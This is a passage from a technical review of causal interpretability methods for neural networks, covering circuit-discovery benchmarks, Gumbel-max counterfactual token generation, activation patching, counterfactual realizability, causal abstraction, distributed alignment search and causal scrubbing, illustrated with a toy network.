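*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares these methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. At each size, it keeps the highest-scoring edges and gives the rest their values from a source prompt. One score is the area between the resulting faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. A second test uses a model trained to implement a known circuit and measures how often a true edge outranks a false one, so higher is better and chance is 0.5.

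| Method | Names task, GPT-2 | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution, source values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
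| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution, source values | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2, but on Qwen it did far worse than the gradient estimates meant to approximate it. On the known circuit it did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when thousands change together.

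The choice of test also changes the ranking. Attribution with mean values was among the weaker edge methods on GPT-2 but came second on the known circuit. The faithfulness scores favour methods that use source values, because the benchmark evaluates circuits with source values too. The node scores aren't directly comparable with the edge scores, because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A node circuit can therefore include far fewer components than an edge circuit of the same size.

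Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. The later *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing relevance backwards, and reports that this works well for edges too. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), also later, separates scoring the edges from selecting them. Greedy selection, which adds one edge at a time, can miss a better combination.

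The size of a circuit depends on how faithful it must be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines size as the smallest number of edges, among the sizes tested, that reaches a faithfulness target of at least 85%, and reports the result at several such targets. It keeps this number separate from the area under the whole curve, which also gives credit to circuits that recover only a small part of the behaviour.

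The source prompts may matter even more. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different source prompts for the same task lead to systematically different circuits, and that circuits found with one template don't always carry over to paraphrases. Mueller and colleagues partly agree, since they think the source prompt helps define the task.

Zhang and colleagues' own method searches for a circuit without source prompts. It computes gradients for many paraphrases of the same prompts and looks for directions those gradients share. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of edge attribution methods. But their evaluation replaces activations with values from corrupted prompts, so the scores still depend on the choice of those prompts. The method also ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges,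 so it can't show which of them pass information to each other.

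## Counterfactuals: what a particular run would have produced

Circuit scores and ablation results are usually averages over many prompts. Someone looking at a single reply may want to know something narrower, such as whether the model would still have written it with one attention head switched off. The standard way to answer such a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Work out from what happened which values the exogenous variables had, or how probable each value is.
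2. **Action.** Change the mechanism in question.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything else, keeping the exogenous values from step 1.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines the counterfactual distribution as what the altered model produces when its exogenous variables follow P(U | V = v) instead of P(U), where v is what happened. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines counterfactuals for policies, so the action in step 2 can be a soft intervention instead of setting a variable to a constant.

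If we know only that the toy network's output was 2, we can infer that the input was 1, because y = 2x². Setting m to 6 and recomputing with x still at 1 shows that y would have been 6 in that run. An interventional question leaves out the step of inferring the input from the output. If the three inputs are equally likely, do(m = 6) makes y 6, 12 or 18, each with probability 1/3.

### One run, three answers

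The toy network has no randomness, so we add a final step that samples a token, as a language model does. This step emits token 1 with probability y/20 and token 0 otherwise. On one run with x = 1, the network emitted token 1, which had a probability of only 0.1. The counterfactual question is whether it would still have emitted token 1 on that run if a had been 3.

With a at 3, y is 18 and token 1 has a probability of 0.9. It's tempting to give that as the answer, but 0.9 is the probability for a new run. The original run used particular random numbers, and the answer depends on what the sampler would have done with them. Here are three possible samplers:

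- **Threshold.** It draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and emits token 1 if u is below y/20.
- **Separate draws.** It has an independent random number for each possible value of y, and emits token 1 if the number for the current y is below y/20.
- **Reversed threshold.** It works like the threshold sampler if y is at most 10. For larger y, it emits token 1 if u is at least 1 − y/20.

All three samplers emit token 1 with probability y/20 for every y from 0 to 20, so every intervention gives the same token probabilities under all three. They differ in what this run would have produced at y = 18. With the threshold and reversed samplers, u must have been below 0.1. The threshold sampler would have emitted token 1 again, since u is also below 0.9. The reversed sampler would have emitted token 0, because at y = 18 it emits token 1 only if u is at least 0.1. With separate draws, the number for y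 = 2 gives no information about the number for y = 18, so the probability of token 1 is 0.9.

The table shows how often each pair of outcomes occurs among all runs with x = 1:

| Token with a = 1, token with a = 3 | Threshold | Separate draws | Reversed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Chance of token 1 with a = 3, given token 1 with a = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

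In every column, token 1 has a total probability of 0.1 with a = 1 and 0.9 with a = 3. Experiments on new runs can measure those totals but not how the outcomes under a = 1 pair with those under a = 3. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) presents a general method that separates the two. The analyst keeps the interventional probabilities, which are typically testable, and chooses the pairing separately, a choice the paper calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". Joshi and colleagues ask whether anyone can construct tasks where interventional and counterfactual answers provably diverge, and these samplers are a small example of such a task.

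The probabilities before and after a change sometimes limit what could have happened in individual runs. If the change had raised the probability of token 1 from 0.1 to 0.95 instead of 0.9, at least 5% of all runs would give token 1 both with and without the change. At least half of the runs that originally gave token 1 would therefore give it again, whichever sampler was used.

In real software, the sampling code determines which token the run would have produced. A researcher who has the sampler and its seed can look up the random numbers and recompute the token. But the token then depends partly on the sampler, so a programmer could change which token results without altering the network's weights or output probabilities.

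### Fixing the noise in a language model

A simple way to sample a token is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, draw a random number u from the interval, and take the token whose section contains it. With more than two tokens, the counterfactuals then depend on the order of the vocabulary. Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of tokens A, B and C from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the original run produced B. If the order is A, B, C, then u was between 0.5 and 0.75. That section now belongs to C, so the run would certainly have produced C. If the order is B, A, C, then B has the section from 0 to 0.25 before and after the intervention, so the run would certainly have produced B.

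The *Gumbel-max* method adds a separate random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, so the result doesn't depend on the order. If these numbers are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. In the example, B would have come up again with probability 0.8.

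Gumbel-max also has *counterfactual stability*: an intervention can change the token only to one whose probability it multiplied by a larger factor than it did the original token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens. If a run produced A and the intervention raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the run would still have produced A. With only two tokens, Gumbel-max is equivalent to the threshold sampler, so it gives the answer 1 for the toy network.

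Chatzi and colleagues studied changes to the prompt, such as renaming a story's protagonist. They generated the original and counterfactual texts with the same noise, and found that the two were more similar under Gumbel-max sampling than under sampling that divides up an interval. Stability favours similar texts by design, so the similarity isn't evidence that Gumbel-max gives the true counterfactuals.

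Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose noise nobody saved. For each position in the text, they reconstruct noise that could have produced the observed token:

1. Compute the original model's logits, and draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
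3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is the noise.

The next step is to run the altered model with the same noise at each position, drawing fresh noise if the new text is longer than the original. Many noise values could have produced the original text, so repeating the procedure can produce different counterfactuals.

They used this to look for side effects of common interventions on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For each intervention, the original model generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens, each from the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence. One intervention used MEMIT, the successor to ROME, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another used it to move koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Neither edit should affect unrelated sentences, but the counterfactuals differed from the originals by a normalised edit distance of 10–15%. These two edits were the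 most precise of the interventions tested, which also included steering for truthfulness and gender, and fine-tuning to follow instructions.

Ravfogel and colleagues also took 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. Unrelated details changed too. In one counterfactual that placed the Louvre in Rome, its founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

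The edit distance includes more than the intervention's direct effects. Once one token differs, the model computes all later logits from a different text. The noise is also fixed to each position, so if the new text has an extra word early on, each later word is chosen with the noise reconstructed for its neighbour. The distance therefore measures how much the whole text changes, and is a weaker measure of how many unrelated associations the edit disturbed.

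Both groups have to assume that the model samples by Gumbel-max. Ravfogel and colleagues derive Gumbel-max from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed score, independent noise from one common distribution is added to every score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. They prove that with more than two options, this process matches softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. But no experiment on output probabilities can show that a sampler works this way. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the choice by its simplicity and long use, and acknowledge that other stable samplers exist and may give different counterfactuals.

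*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely than it would be in a new run of the altered model, as with the rise from 0.25 to 0.8 for token B. This can preserve a word even when the changed context gives it a different meaning. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates counterfactual student writing, recovers noise from a reference text and uses the same tendency to control how closely the new text resembles it. If a student wrote the reference, the recovered noise describes how the model could have produced the text, not how the student did.

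### Is a patched run a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues class activation patching as interventional rather than counterfactual. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have written if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model needed for the abduction and prediction steps. They also class subspace swaps as interventional, which test whether a prediction holds across pairs of inputs without justifying what stays fixed for an individual run.

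The definitions support an argument for the opposite conclusion. It has four premises:

1. A structural causal model, the values of its exogenous variables and an intervention together determine the counterfactual.
2. A forward pass is a structural causal model, and the researcher has all its mechanisms.
3. Its only exogenous variable is the prompt, which the researcher recorded.
4. Patching runs the same prompt through the same weights with one activation changed, and recomputes whatever depends on it.

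If all four hold, abduction is trivial because the researcher already knows the only exogenous value. The patched run then carries out the other two steps, and its output is the counterfactual for the original run. The Colosseum prompt only supplies the constant.

The first premise follows from the definition of a counterfactual, and the second from having the network's code, at least when the question is about activations. Joshi and colleagues describe abduction as finding what determined "Paris" besides the activations they recorded. In a deterministic pass, the prompt and the weights determine everything, so there is nothing else to find.

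The third premise can fail, for example if a server's batch size changes the rounding. A researcher can check for this by patching an activation with its own original value. If the output differs from the original run's, something other than the prompt has changed. The fourth premise describes what patching code does, unless the researcher also freezes other components. Freezing them, as in path patching, gives the counterfactual for a different intervention.

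The opposing argument therefore holds for the Eiffel Tower question as stated. The same reasoning applies to the claim that a component was necessary on a single prompt, which Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual. They take it to mean that setting the component to zero would have changed the output, and one ablated run is enough to check that.

Many papers report averages, which don't show how an intervention changed each run. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and patching raises this to 60. The patch may have turned 20 compliant replies into refusals and left the rest alone, or it may have reversed all 100 decisions. The two refusal rates measure the patch's interventional effect, but they can't distinguish these cases. A researcher who saved each prompt's result with and without the patch also has the counterfactuals.

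Sampled text is a second exception, because the random numbers are exogenous too. A patched run with fresh random numbers produces a new sample from the altered model, so differences from the original text may come from the patch or from the new random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues note that many studies instead have the altered model always choose its most likely token, which doesn't recover the counterfactual of a sampled text either. If the original run also chose the most likely token every time, it used no random numbers, and the argument applies to the whole text.

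The argument is weakest for concepts. For example, we might ask whether a network would have refused a request if it hadn't represented the request as harmful. In a simple high-level model, the network might refuse if a request seems harmful or if some other trigger is present, with the other trigger treated as unexplained noise. In the network itself, the prompt determines both, so patching harmfulness and rerunning the same prompt keeps the other trigger as it was, but only if the patch changes nothing else. If the patched direction also carries part of the other trigger, the run still gives the right counterfactual for that direction but the wrong one for harmfulness, and the output wouldn't reveal the mistake.

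### Which counterfactuals an experiment can produce

Experiments on people can sample from some counterfactual distributions. Researchers long assumed that the fundamental problem of causal inference made this impossible, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) reasons this way. In the earlier example of patients choosing between a doctor and an AI system, researchers could ask each patient which they would choose, then assign them to one or the other at random. This would show how people who prefer the AI fare with the doctor.

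Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out how far such experiments can go. They call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from it. This differs from being identified, which means that researchers can calculate it from data they have and assumptions they make. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the distinction and adds that the samples must preserve how the different outcomes of the same unit go together. (A unit is one case, such as a patient.)

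The most important action is *counterfactual randomisation*, which sets the value that some of a variable's children receive without erasing the variable's natural value. It is an edge intervention carried out in the world. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, auditors suspect that an AI system for issuing speeding tickets penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because other road users react to it. The auditors therefore edit the traffic footage so that the system receives images of a red car, while the car's speed still reflects its real colour, blue. This isolates the direct effect of colour, which ordinary randomised data would not identify in this example.

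In another example, a college uses one model for admissions and another for financial aid. The college can send the models the same application under different names and observe one applicant's two outcomes under two perceived races. This assumes that only the name reveals the applicant's race. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of such models trained with interventional measures of fairness, and nearly half had a counterfactual disparity above 5%. Models trained directly on the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed below that level.

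These experiments are limited by the assumption that a unit can go through each mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. Even after an antidote, the patient may have a tolerance to the drug, which in effect makes them a different unit.

From this assumption, Raghavan and Bareinboim derive a test of whether an experimenter who can intervene on every arrow can sample a given distribution. The experimenter lists the outcomes of interest and every variable they depend on, each under the changes that apply to it. An experiment can sample the distribution if and only if no variable appears under two different sets of changes. The fundamental problem of causal inference follows as a special case, because a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are the same variable under two different changes.

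This is how the test would apply if the toy network were a system that could run only once per unit and whose rules were unknown:

| What the experimenter wants to know about one unit | Variable needed twice | Realizable? | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, had a been 3 | None | Yes | 2 |
| The natural a, and y had a been 3 | None | Yes | 2.25 |
| y, had only its direct use of a been 3 | None | Yes | 2.5 |
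| The actual y, and y had a been 3 | y | No | 3 |
| y, had x been 3 only along x → a → m → y | a | No | 3 |

The fractional layers come from *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025), which divides the space between Pearl's second and third layers. In layer 2.25, the experimenter can record a variable's natural value and then give a single new value to all its children. In layer 2.5, each child can receive a different value. Each layer contains the ones below it.

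Each layer also has its own kind of graphical model. With a model for a higher layer, researchers can answer more questions, but they have to make assumptions that are harder to test. The formula for direct effects needs only the assumptions of layer 2.5. Experiments with counterfactual randomisation can in principle test all of these, but ordinary trials can't check one of them, an independence between conflicting assignments. A full third-layer model adds assumptions about pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. One such assumption might be that a patient's side effects with and without a drug, taken as a pair, are unrelated to whether the patient would choose the drug. Yang and Bareinboim recommend using the weakest model that is enough to answer the question.

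Data from these experiments may also help with counterfactuals that no experiment can sample. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies which further quantities researchers can calculate from this data and gives bounds for others.

### Networks that can run twice

A neural network, unlike the patient, doesn't develop a tolerance between runs, so the once-only assumption doesn't hold for it. The actual y from one run and the y for a = 3 from another therefore count as two outcomes of the same unit. The last row of the table needs only two copies of a. Saving the prompt and any random numbers makes every counterfactual about the network's own activations available, including those that Raghavan and Bareinboim rule out for patients.

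Some uses of a model require the assumption again. A commercial service may not reveal the random numbers behind a reply, so each new request is a new unit. Its users can estimate how often each token appears before and after a change to the prompt, but they can't tell which of the three samplers the service resembles. The same problem arises when a run includes something outside the network that nobody can copy. If an AI agent has emailed someone and received an answer, running the agent again can show what else it would have written, but not how that person would have replied.

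## From intervention results to claims about the mechanism

Running a network again with an altered activation shows what the alteration does, but explaining how the network produces a behaviour takes a further step. In one experiment on the toy network, overwriting m raised the output from 2 to 6. The description "the network doubles its input, then multiplies the result by the input" covers the whole computation, so it also predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run. Researchers test such descriptions by checking many of these predictions.

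### Causal abstraction

The description can be written as a small causal model, with variables such as "the doubled input". This high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if it simplifies the network accurately. In *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Zhang (2024) traces the mathematical groundwork for causal abstraction to 2017 and the first formal definition to Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in 2018.

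To compare the two models, a researcher needs a mapping between them. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of network variables, and specifies which activations of that group stand for which value. Network variables outside every group play no part in the description. Write N for the network, H for the high-level model, τ for the translation of activations into high-level values, and i* for the high-level counterpart of an intervention i. For every i that has a counterpart, the requirement is

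τ(solution of N under i) = solution of H under i*

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then applying it to the high-level model. For example, suppose the high-level model H has the rules D = 2x and y = x × D, and D corresponds to m in the toy network. At input 1, do(m = 6) gives m = 6 and y = 6, which translate into D = 6 and y = 6. Setting D to 6 in H at the same input gives the same values.

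A claim about a network's mechanism needs more support than agreement on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, p and q. Two hidden units compute p − q and q − p, with negative results replaced by 0, a third computes p + q, and the output is half the sum of the three. They simplify the network by ignoring the third unit and merging the other two into one variable that records only which number is larger. The resulting description, "find out which number is larger, then output it", gives the correct output for every input.

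The description fails under intervention, although Geiger and colleagues present it as a valid abstraction. On the input (6, 1), the first two units are 5 and 0. When we insert those values into a run on (1, 4), the high-level model treats the first number as the larger and outputs 1, while the network outputs half of 5 + 0 + 5, which is 5. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the description leaves out.

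### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers can rarely test every intervention, so they usually use only activation patching, also called interchange intervention. They patch the group of activations that stands for a high-level variable, make the corresponding swap in the high-level model, and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree.

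The toy network has three possible base inputs and three possible source inputs, so there are nine swaps for any one variable. Here are the results for two algorithms that both compute 2x², with the intermediate variable placed at a, m or d:

| Algorithm | Placed at a | Placed at m | Placed at d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double, then multiply by the input: D = 2x, y = x × D | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
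| Square, then double: Q = x², y = 2Q | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

With base 1 and source 3, the first algorithm predicts 1 × 6 = 6. Patching m produces 6, but patching a produces 18. The second algorithm predicts 2 × 9 = 18, so it fits a and not m. Every cell contains at least three agreements because three of the nine swaps use the same input as base and source, which changes nothing. Any algorithm with the right outputs therefore has an IIA of at least 33% in this example.

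Both algorithms score 100% at some location in the network. The second does so at a, although a is only a copy of the input. The mapping does the squaring when it translates a = 3 into Q = 9, and the network computes the square later, when it multiplies a by m. The perfect score shows that the output responds to a as it should respond to Q under the algorithm, but not that the network has computed a square by that point.

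Geiger and colleagues work through a larger example called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three kinds of shape there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations with separate sources for the two intermediate variables. They built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it matched the algorithm on every swap.

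For a trained network, IIA is usually calculated from a sample of swaps. It compares only the outputs, whereas the definition of causal abstraction compares every high-level variable. IIA is also an average, so a score of 95% could mean scattered errors or complete failure on one kind of input. Beckers and colleagues have proposed using the largest discrepancy instead, which would expose such a failure.

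### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which activations stand for "the first pair matches". *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the mapping, using the subspace swaps described earlier:

1. Write down an algorithm, and choose one of its variables, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates to reserve for the variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations.
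3. Pick a base and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would output if the variable had its source value.
4. In the network, swap the reserved coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back and let the later layers compute.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights alone. Repeat with new pairs.

The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training. Patching whole neurons is a fixed-value intervention, but DAS uses transforming interventions, because each swap keeps the part of the activation outside the reserved coordinates.

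A later version, Boundless DAS, learns settings that the original found by brute-force search. According to Zhang, its developers applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple numerical reasoning task. They found activations that matched true-or-false variables in a proposed algorithm, and the match held when they varied the inputs and the surrounding context.

In step 5, the training target is the algorithm's answer, so DAS searches for evidence in favour of a hypothesis. How strongly a high score supports that hypothesis therefore depends on how much freedom the search had to fit the target.

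### Causal scrubbing

While DAS tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect, causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether changes that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis have no effect.

The hypothesis lists the parts of the network that matter and the property of the input that each one carries. The researcher replaces each listed part's activation with its value on a random input that shares that property with the original input, and each unlisted part's activation with its value on any random input. The researcher works backwards from the output and draws inputs separately for each path. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

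Suppose someone claims that m matters only because it records whether the input is 1. Then m may be swapped freely between inputs 2 and 3:

| Input | Allowed values of m | Resulting y | Normal y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 or 6 | 8 or 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 or 6 | 12 or 18 | 18 |

The average squared error is 8.7. Drawing m from all three inputs, as if it carried no information about the input, gives an error of 25.8. On a scale where that error counts as 0% and the intact network as 100%, the hypothesis explains 66% of what m does. The hypothesis is partly right, since m separates input 1 from the others, but m also separates input 2 from input 3.

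In this report's terms, causal scrubbing is a soft intervention with a random rule, applied to paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested induction heads with the simple version, in which a path matters either completely or not at all.

A weak hypothesis can pass the test without explaining anything. For example, "m records exactly which input the network received" permits no swaps, so it scores 100%. The test also depends only on how a hypothesis groups the inputs, so scrubbing can't distinguish "m carries 2x" from "m carries x²", which both put each input in its own group. IIA did distinguish them, because it also measures how the swapped value affects the output.

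### When the mapping does the work

DAS normally uses rotations, on the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that without it, the test becomes almost uninformative.

The toy network shows how, if we extend its rules to all positive numbers. Try to place the doubled input D at the pair (a, d), before the network has doubled anything. With a rotation of the pair and a swap of one coordinate, at most four of the nine swaps give the right output. Now use a curved mapping instead:

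u = d, v = a²/d

In an ordinary run, a and d both equal x, so u and v do too. The variable v stands for D, with D = 2v. To swap v from source s into base b, we keep u = b, set v = s and convert back to a and d, which gives d = b and a = √(bs). The network then computes m = 2√(bs) and y = 2bs, exactly matching the algorithm's output. With base 1 and source 3, a becomes 1.73 and y becomes 6. All nine swaps succeed.

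The mapping achieved this by storing the base input in d, which the network ignores, and setting a to whatever value would make the later rules produce the required answer. The mapping itself performed the multiplication that the algorithm calls for.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect mapping of this kind exists for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, as long as interventions only insert values that come from runs on other inputs. Their other conditions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Every layer must also keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and have some activation that leads to each possible output. Since a layer's activations then identify the input, the mapping itself can compute everything else from them.

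A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also tried. In place of a rotation they trained a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space and still convert back. On the hierarchical equality task, with vectors in place of shapes, they studied a small network with three hidden layers:

- With rotations, the score for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find early on.
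- With curved mappings, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, and the apparent location disappeared.
- With the most complex mapping, a network with random weights scored over 80%.

They then used the two-name task to test four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Curved mappings reached 100% on untrained versions of all four models. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer mapping fitted it almost perfectly at every stage they tested, including before training. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a network that solves the task, so the evidence for them is experimental.

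In practice, nonlinear mappings did not fit every algorithm. One equality algorithm copies the first of the four vectors and does the rest in a single step, and nonlinear mappings stayed at around 50% accuracy for it on held-out data. A mapping trained on 1,000 examples fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it could no longer memorise them. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity.

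### Restricting the mapping and changing the inputs

The obvious fix is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, scores for linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training, as they should if the test measures what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal justification. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the mappings may have learned some of the task too. A rotation will also miss a variable that the network stores along a curve. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings where there is reason to believe that the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, a problem that researchers also debated for probes and never settled.

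Testing on new inputs is another remedy. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same set of names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex mappings failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the curved mapping still scored 100% and the linear one still scored fairly high. This is the most encouraging result in their paper because the test distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, though the result comes from a single layer of one model.

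Testing on new inputs doesn't always help. The equality task used randomly drawn vectors, so its test inputs were also new, and the random network still exceeded 80%. A useful test set has to differ from the training set in a way that would make a mapping fail if it had merely learned the task. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives some indication of whether the test set does this, much as random networks provide a baseline for probes.

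### How many descriptions fit one network

Even without elaborate mappings, a network may fit more than one description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the descriptions that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

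They searched in two directions, the first of which starts with circuits. They deleted every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

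The second direction starts with an algorithm and searches for groups of neurons that match its variables with an IIA of 100%. With only two candidate algorithms, this search found 159 such mappings, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

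These totals overstate how much the descriptions conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two descriptions as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so a circuit with one redundant connection adds to the count. The circuit search is also a lenient test, since a circuit only has to give the right answers with everything else deleted. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence, because they passed tests that intervened on the algorithm's variables.

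It is hard to know how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. Size alone is therefore unlikely to remove the problem, but the part they searched was still tiny.

One proposal is to choose the simplest description. Méloux and colleagues doubt this is enough, because it would mean rejecting a completely different description of the network for having one extra node. They think it is more promising to require a description to account for more of the network and to give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out.

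The toy network suggests why this could work. "Square, then double" scored 100% at a, but it didn't specify what m holds. Suppose it must cover both variables, with the square at a and the doubled square at m. Patching m from input 3 into input 1 should then give 18, but the network gives 6. The algorithm can match this result only if it converts the two values back into x and 2x before multiplying them, which makes it the first algorithm with different labels.

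### Who decides what the variables are

All these tests begin after someone has chosen the high-level variables. Zhang recounts an example from medicine that motivated the 2017 work on causal abstraction. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol could both increase and decrease the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Raising it can therefore mean different interventions, and no analysis of the total could have given a consistent answer.

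A claim that some attention head makes a model truthful depends on what "truthful" means. It might mean that the model avoids false statements, admits when it is unsure, or agrees with a list of reference answers, and changing the head could affect each of these differently. Causal inference can analyse any of the three once somebody has defined it, but it can't determine which one the word should stand for. A person has to look at examples and judge whether the variable matches what they meant, which is partly subjective.

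Methods that find features without labels also involve this choice. Joshi and colleagues argue that human supervision still enters through the variety in the training data and the names people give the features afterwards. They point out that any invertible remixing of an autoencoder's coordinates can reconstruct the data equally well, so a label such as "speech" or "music" may apply to a feature in one solution but not in another. A penalty for using many features narrows the options but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Restricting DAS to rotations is also a choice.

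The interpretation is partly subjective, but it isn't arbitrary. Once the variable and the mapping are fixed, anyone who repeats the toy experiment will find that D fits m on all nine swaps. Researchers can also open the earlier judgement to inspection by publishing their definition and a sample of labelled examples. Someone who disagrees can then apply a different definition and check whether the result still holds. This can't rule out descriptions that use variables nobody has thought of.

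### Claims that go beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers and placed each claim on Pearl's three layers twice, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording suggested. A probe is observational, so it counts as first-layer. If the paper says that a network layer "encodes" a concept, the wording counts as third-layer, which makes a gap of two. Describing an activation patching result as "the circuit" for a task makes a gap of one.

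Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had wording stronger than the method supported, with a 95% interval of 44 to 63%. Most gaps were a single layer, and 12.4% of all claims had a gap of two layers. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so limited space doesn't explain it. Papers on circuit discovery had an average rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied work.

The headline figure depends on how one reads ordinary phrases, since "the circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found". The rate fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions of phrasing. They also ignored hedges, so they counted "may encode" the same as "encodes".

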